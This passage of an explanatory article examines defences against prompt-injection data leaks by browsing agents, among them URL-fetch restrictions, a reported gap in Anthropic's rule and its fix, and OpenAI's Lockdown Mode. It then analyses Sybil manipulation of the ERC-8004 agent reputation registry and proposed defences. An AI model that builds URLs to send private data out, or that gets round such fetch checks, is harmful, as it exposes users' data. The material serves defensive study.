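Anthropic also restricts individual requests, but without an index of the web. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* describes a rule that lets Claude fetch only URLs that have already appeared in the conversation, such as those supplied by the user or returned by a web search. Under this rule, Maria's agent could open the first hotel URL if a search had found it, but not the version it composed by adding Maria's name.

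An attacker may be able to get around this rule by putting a URL into the conversation. Willison (2025) considered the ban on composed URLs the most protective part, but noted that many applications paste outsiders' text into what counts as the user's message. Willison (2026) reported that a researcher had found a gap in the rule, and that Anthropic had closed it by stopping the tool from following links on pages it had fetched. OpenAI's version allows a URL only if OpenAI's own crawler has recorded it, so a link on a page the agent is reading is not enough.

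Anthropic also warns of a remaining risk. It advises developers worried about leaks to turn the tool off, limit the number of requests or restrict the tool to safe domains. Willison considers a domain allowlist the stronger protection, provided that nobody can use any of the listed domains to collect stolen data, which is hard to ensure.

OpenAI also offers a stricter setting, Lockdown Mode, for people who handle sensitive information. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that browsing in this mode uses only stored copies of pages, so no live browsing request leaves OpenAI's network. An outside website never receives the URL, whatever it contains. OpenAI first sold the mode to organisations and extended it to personal accounts in June.

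The added protection removes much of what makes a browsing agent useful. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* lists Deep Research, agent mode and downloading files for analysis among the lost features, along with search results that may be out of date or missing. A stored page or an uploaded file can still contain a prompt injection, and connected apps can still leak data. Lockdown Mode doesn't change Codex's network access.

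### Judging a request instead of a site

A domain score predicts how a site will behave, whereas OpenAI's check tests whether the crawler has already recorded the requested URL. An attacker can make a domain look popular or register it for ten years, but neither changes whether the crawler has recorded a URL that contains Maria's name.

This advantage applies to only one kind of harm. The crawler records public pages without approving them, so its record may include scams and malware. An operator who replaced a blocklist with this check would lose protection against known malicious sites. The two methods protect against different harms, so an agent that handles private data on the open web needs both.

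The check also still relies on users when the crawler has no record of a URL. Let *n* be the number of URLs an agent tries to open, *c* the share that the crawler has recorded, and *s* the share of the remainder for which the agent finds a substitute without asking the user. Then

number of warnings = *n*(1 − *c*)(1 − *s*).

If an agent tries to open 100 URLs and the crawler has recorded 95 of them, the user sees five warnings, or one if the agent finds substitutes for four of the unrecorded URLs. These numbers are assumptions, since OpenAI's announcement doesn't report how much of the web the crawler covers or how often warnings appear. Coverage probably varies by task. An agent that reads old news articles should rarely need an unrecorded URL, while one that checks room prices for particular dates may need them constantly.

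Substitutes reduce the number of warnings but put sites that the crawler hasn't reached at a disadvantage, such as a small hotel's site that went online this morning. OpenAI's check treats these new sites much as an allowlist does, except that agents can open a site's public pages once the crawler has visited it, even if the site hasn't established a good record.

When a warning about a URL does appear, the user can judge it more easily than a warning about a domain. A user can't easily tell whether example.com is honest, but she can see her own name in a URL and decide whether it belongs there. This works only if the private detail is readable and she hasn't already dismissed dozens of similar warnings.

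A developer could instead let a second model decide about unrecorded URLs. In Anthropic's experiment, its reviewing model blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%. A similar model might review URLs more reliably than tired users do, but using one would make the check depend on a model's predictions again, as it does for coding agents.

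## A public reputation registry for AI agents

Agents sometimes hire other agents. A company's purchasing agent might find a translation agent online, send it a contract and pay it a few cents, even though neither operator has heard of the other. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that no central authority governs agents that meet on the open internet. ERC-8004, a standard for public records about agents, lets buyers consult other clients' reviews instead. It went live in January 2026 on the Ethereum blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together so that no single company can quietly change or delete an entry.

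### Three registries

*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed three registries. The Identity Registry gives each agent a number and links it to a file that describes what the agent does and how to contact it. The Reputation Registry stores clients' reviews. The Validation Registry is meant to store independent checks of an agent's work, for example by a validator who repeats the task and would lose a deposit for reporting falsely.

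Singh (2026), in *What is ERC-8004?*, describes how a buyer would use the registries. The purchasing agent searches the Identity Registry for translators, opens a candidate's file and reads its reviews and any validation results. It then agrees on the task with the translator and pays through x402, a protocol for small automatic payments over the web. Afterwards it posts a review for the next buyer, ideally with proof of payment. Singh reported in September that the developers had withdrawn the Validation Registry from the official release to rework it, so validation results are unavailable for now.

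A review is a number with up to two tags, such as "uptime", that show what the number measures. The registry has no official score. It can average the reviews from reviewers the buyer lists, and it leaves more sophisticated ratings to outside services. Early in the discussion of the standard, some participants argued that a single official score would encourage monopoly and gaming.

Anyone may review an agent except its owner and authorised operators. An earlier draft on Ethereum's standards site required the agent to sign a permission before a client could review it. Fake clients could still inflate an agent's rating, according to the draft. The rule might also have let a bad agent avoid criticism by withholding permission.

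An agent's identity is a token that its owner can sell, and the reviews go with it. A buyer can acquire a good record as easily as the researchers acquired Salesforce's expired domain. Singh also warns that a new version of the underlying model can change an agent's behaviour overnight, so that older reviews no longer describe how it behaves.

### What the registries contained

For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and review on the three busiest blockchains, Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base, up to 13 May 2026. They found 173,473 registered agents and 155,300 reviews. The registry then grew quickly, reaching more than 550,000 registered identities by October, according to *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026).

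Few of the agents in the May data were ready for customers. Only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BSC and 15% on Base had a valid file that listed at least one service. The same description of a trading agent appeared in 49,187 registrations, nearly all on BSC. Empty entries aren't necessarily fraudulent, because some platforms register identities in bulk and hand them to users later. One account on Base had passed 6,909 of its 6,975 identities to different addresses.

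Reviewing was even more concentrated than registration. On BSC, just 76 reviewers wrote all 29,444 reviews.

### Why the average score means little

The registry met none of the four conditions that Xiong and colleagues set for trusting an agent's average score: the reviews are comparable, a few extreme reviews can't distort the score, there is evidence of real transactions, and manipulating the score costs more than it gains.

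Reviews are comparable only if they measure the same thing on the same scale. Suppose two translators each have one report of their uptime (the share of time they are available) and one rating out of five.

| | Uptime | Rating out of 5 | Average with uptime as a percentage | Average with uptime as a fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translator A | 99% | 2 | 50.5 | 1.50 |
| Translator B | 90% | 5 | 47.5 | 2.95 |

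The winner changes from translator A to translator B if the reviewer writes uptime as 0.99 instead of 99, although nothing about the translators has changed. When uptime is written as a percentage, a perfect customer rating also cuts translator B's score almost in half, from the 90 it would get on uptime alone.

Buyers can filter reviews by tag, but reviewers disagree about what the tags mean. On Ethereum, the scores in the 19 reviews tagged "review" ranged from 3 to 100, with a median of 4, so some reviewers were evidently scoring out of five and others out of 100. Reviewers on Base entered agents' revenues in the same field, with values of up to 4,971.

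An average also gives way to a single extreme review, because the registry accepts numbers as large as 10³⁸. The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 reviews with an average of 99.9, and one more could have brought it to zero. Capping reviews at 100 would prevent this, but would leave most agents easy to promote. If an agent has *n* reviews with an average of *m*, the number of perfect reviews it needs to reach a target *t* is

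*k* = *n*(*t* − *m*) / (100 − *t*), rounded up.

An agent with four reviews averaging 85 needs two more to reach 90. On each blockchain, the median agent in the team's analysis needed one. Using the median review instead of the average would force a manipulator to supply about half of all the reviews, but that is still few for most agents; on Ethereum, for example, rated agents had two reviews each on average.

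On each blockchain, between 98.7% and 100% of reviews included neither proof of payment nor a link to a task as evidence of a real transaction. Some reviewers might have paid without mentioning it, so the team also searched the payment records on Base and found that 93.8% of reviewers there had made no payment of the kind x402 normally uses.

Manipulation was also very cheap. Reviewers pay only the blockchain's transaction fee, so raising the median agent's score above 90 cost $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BSC and $0.0027 on Base. Even the $5 domain on Salesforce's list cost about 90 times as much as the manipulation on Ethereum. The median Base agent with payments that the team could trace had received $0.70, or 259 times the cost of changing its score.

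Xiong and colleagues compared the scores of 159 agents with reviews on both the BSC and Base blockchains and found no significant correlation between the two. Nearly all the agents scored between 90 and 100 on BSC, but their scores on Base ranged from 40 to 100. If the scores measured quality, an agent should do about equally well on both.

In the standard's defence, it warns against unfiltered averages and requires buyers to choose whose reviews to count. Singh argues that its purpose is to put reviews in one public format, and that serious users will count only those from known clients or with proof of payment. But a buyer new to the market doesn't know any clients, and Xiong and colleagues found that the services expected to rate reviewers did not yet exist.

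### How many reviewers are false

Sybil identities are multiple identities that one party runs while presenting them as independent. A new blockchain account, or wallet, needs some of the blockchain's own currency to pay transaction fees, so the team looked for Sybils by tracing that money. It identified the account that first funded each reviewer's wallet, then the account that first funded that one, and so on. It flagged reviewers whose funding led back to the same source, even if they were on different blockchains.

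| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Reviews from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Rated agents with no reviews left after removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Across the three blockchains, about 82% of the rated agents would lose every review they had.

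A shared source of money suggests coordination but doesn't prove it. Many unrelated customers of a cryptocurrency exchange may receive their first funds from the same account, and Xiong and colleagues don't mention excluding exchanges. They call the groups "candidate" campaigns and give no false positive rate.

The behaviour of the largest groups makes coordination much more likely. One account on BSC had funded 20 reviewers who wrote 21,863 reviews, about three quarters of the blockchain's total, and 73% of those reviews gave a score of exactly 70. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets that each gave a score of 100 to ten agents, and all but one of the wallets then became inactive. This operator funded the wallets through a smart contract, a program that runs on the blockchain, and the main count excludes contracts as funding sources. The flags therefore probably miss some coordinated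 reviewers, as well as catching some innocent ones.

Reviews with proof of payment are harder to interpret. On Base, flagged reviewers wrote 92.6% of them, the same share as for reviews without any evidence. Xiong and colleagues conclude that the proofs mean little because nobody checks them. However, 669 of the 770 proofs referred to real payments, nearly all made through one marketplace. If that marketplace also supplied its customers' first funds, the team may have flagged genuine customers. But operators who paid their own agents would leave similar records.

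Flagged reviews tended to raise scores on Ethereum and lower them on BSC. Among Ethereum agents that still had reviews after the flagged ones were removed, the median score fell by 11 points, as one would expect if the flagged reviewers had inflated it. On BSC, removing flagged reviews raised scores by a median of 9.1 points. An automated rating service that uses many wallets might produce this pattern without meaning to deceive anyone, but an average that counts its one opinion 20 times is still misleading.

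Xiong and colleagues recommend setting a fixed scale for each tag, replacing the average with a more robust measure and requiring a verifiable transaction behind each review. They would also limit the influence of each funding source and make influence more expensive as more money depends on the score. They have not tested these changes. Limiting each source's influence would penalise honest reviewers who happen to use the same exchange, and manipulators would probably adapt to the rule.

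### What theory allows

Three older results help explain why an open registry is hard to protect. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), John Douceur considered a network without a central authority to certify identities. A participant can try to tell real parties from false ones by testing their resources, for instance with a puzzle that takes a lot of computing power. Douceur showed that even if all the tests happen at once, a party with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest participant can pass as ρ parties (rounded down). If the tests happen at different times, it can pass as any number. Letting accepted identities vouch for new ones fails once enough of the accepted ones are false. ERC-8004 has no certifying authority, and its only test is a transaction fee of a few cents or less.

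Friedman and Resnick also proved that no stable arrangement in their model sustains much more cooperation than one that treats newcomers poorly in this way. They assume a large population whose members meet at random, have finite lives, can take a new name for free and occasionally make mistakes. An entry fee would allow others to trust newcomers at once, but it would exclude honest players who expect to earn little.

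In *Sybilproof Reputation Mechanisms* (2005), Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman asked which reputation formulas can resist false identities. They describe a network as participants joined by links of trust, and assume an attacker can add any number of false participants and any links between them. A formula is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of links between participants, not on their names. Counting an agent's customers is an example.

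Cheng and Friedman proved that no symmetric formula can resist false identities, except trivial ones that rate everyone equally. An attacker could in principle copy the whole network, replacing each real participant with a false identity in the copy. The copy of the most trusted participant would have the same pattern of links as the original, so a symmetric formula would have to give both the same score.

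A formula can avoid this result by starting from a participant assumed to be trustworthy, such as the buyer, and measuring how much trust flows outward along the links. Trust must not grow as it passes along a path, and splitting one identity into several must not increase the total trust. Links between false identities then add nothing unless trust reaches them from outside. However, each buyer starts from a different participant, so there is no longer a single public score.

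### Ratings from a buyer's own payments

*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to payment records. The researchers worked at the research arm of Circle, which issues USDC, the dollar-pegged digital currency used for most x402 payments. They collected 66 million x402 payments made on 16 blockchains between March and August 2026. The payments totaled $6.1 million, and the median was one cent.

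To rate an unfamiliar provider for a purchasing agent, Anduin finds other customers of the providers the agent already pays and looks at whom else those customers pay. Suppose the agent has paid a dictionary service $4. Buyer X has paid $8 to the same dictionary and $8 to a new translator, while buyer Y has paid $1 to each. In one version of Anduin, each of these buyers contributes the smallest payment on the path from the agent through that buyer to the translator. X contributes $4 and Y contributes $1, so the translator scores 5.

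More generally, let *b*(*p*) be what the buyer has paid a known provider *p*, and *x*(*p*) what another customer *x* has paid it. The score of a new provider *N* is then

score(*N*) = Σₓ min[ Σₚ min(*b*(*p*), *x*(*p*)), *x*(*N*) ].

A stricter version counts the purchasing agent's $4 only once, no matter how many buyers share the dictionary, and gives the translator 4. A looser version lets heavy customers such as X use more of the combined allowance and gives the translator 8.

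An attacker could create thousands of buyers to pay its own translator and would lose only the fees, so a proof of payment attached to a review is weak evidence. In Anduin, these buyers count only if they have also paid the dictionary service, which keeps the money. Ramji and colleagues prove that an attacker who spends *m* dollars at honest providers can't raise its own score above *m* in any of the three versions, however many identities it creates. The proof assumes that the attacker controls none of the providers the buyer already pays, and that no honest buyer has ever paid the attacker's provider.

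The team then simulated attacks on 813 real buyers, who had together spent $41,331. Under the looser version, becoming the top recommendation for all of them cost an attacker $8,259, or 20% of what the buyers had spent. The same attack cost $358 against a standard recommendation method that counts how many similar buyers use a provider.

Less ambitious attacks were much cheaper. It cost $554 to enter every buyer's top 25 and $291 to rank first for the largest buyer, who had spent $12,612. Attackers also receive the services they pay for, so their net cost may be lower if they can use or resell them.

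This protection reduced accuracy only slightly. With the settings used in the attack test, the looser version ranked the buyer's next provider first in 22.8% of cases, compared with 23.2% for the standard method. But a buyer's next choice isn't necessarily a good one. The ledger records a payment whether or not the work was satisfactory, and 51% of buyer-provider pairs had only one payment between them, so there was often no repeat business to suggest satisfaction.

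### Limits on the money at risk

AgentValve decides whether a payment may go ahead, but doesn't recommend providers. Its purpose is to limit how much a buyer can lose when deceived by a false reputation. Each participant trusts certain others up to a set sum. A payment can go ahead only if one or more paths of trust from the buyer to the provider have enough unused capacity to cover it. AgentValve reserves that capacity until the buyer reports on the work. A good report releases the capacity and increases the buyer's direct trust in the provider by the amount of the payment. A neutral report only releases the capacity, and a bad one destroys it.

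Suppose the honest participants are connected to an attacker's identities by two links of trust worth $10 each. Every payment from an honest buyer to the attacker must cross one of these links, so at most $20 is at risk at any moment. Creating more identities doesn't help the attacker, because they would all be behind the same two links. Zhang and colleagues prove that this kind of limit holds for networks of any shape. In simulations with 10,000 false identities, the amount at risk stayed at the limit, while spending rules based on total good reviews authorised 10,000 times as much.

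Malicious buyers could also file false complaints, much as outsiders got harmless mail servers onto spam blocklists. AgentValve limits the damage by capping the number of links in a path. With a cap of *H* links, false complaints can destroy at most *H* − 1 times what the malicious buyers have paid to honest participants. If the cap is six, each dollar paid could destroy up to $5 of trust between honest participants. The buyers may also have received something useful for their money, so the attack could cost them less than they paid.

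The system would currently block many legitimate purchases. Zhang and colleagues built a trust network of 1,055 participants from real Ethereum transactions and tried to route 100 payments through it. At most half succeeded, and 44 would have failed however long a path was allowed. In a larger, denser artificial network, all the payments succeeded at the most generous settings, so the problem might ease as the market grows.

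Small payments are a poor fit too. Approving a simple payment on Ethereum cost between $0.04 and $0.21, or four to 21 times the one-cent median payment in the Anduin data. Fees are lower on other blockchains, but they would still have to fall a lot for one-cent purchases to make sense.

### Newcomers and providers that turn hostile

Anduin can't rate anything for a buyer with no payment history, and a new provider stays unrated until a connected buyer pays it. Ramji and colleagues suggest that new buyers start from a curated allowlist. Many buyers may never move far beyond it, since only 3,656 of the 136,646 buyers active in the 90 days before the test made another payment in the following 30 days.

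AgentValve instead charges new providers an entry fee of the kind that Friedman and Resnick discussed. A provider that pays a non-refundable $10 receives $10 of trust from a "trust root", a participant that the system assumes to be honest. An attacker gains nothing by splitting the fee among many false identities, but honest newcomers must pay it too. Someone also has to choose the trust roots, so the system again depends on a few trusted parties, the same weakness that made certificate authorities dangerous.

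Neither system can predict that an honest provider will turn hostile, whether through a sale, a new model or a change of plan. Anduin's proof doesn't cover this case, because honest buyers have paid the provider. The provider would keep its good score until those payments fell outside the period Anduin counts, which was 90 days in the main test.

AgentValve still limits the loss at any one moment, but the limit rises as the provider earns trust. After five satisfactory $10 purchases, a buyer has $50 of direct trust in the provider and could lose that much before reporting a problem. Zhang and colleagues say their guarantee covers "a snapshot of risk, not cumulative fraud loss". If the buyer doesn't notice bad work before the reporting deadline, the system treats the purchase as neutral and restores the trust, so the same loss can happen again.

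Both systems also measure harm only by the size of payments. The purchasing agent may pay the translator two cents, but it also hands over the contract, and a leak could cost the company far more than any payment limit. The translation could also contain a prompt injection. An operator who relied on either system would still have to decide which documents the agent may send to an unfamiliar service and what it may do with the reply.
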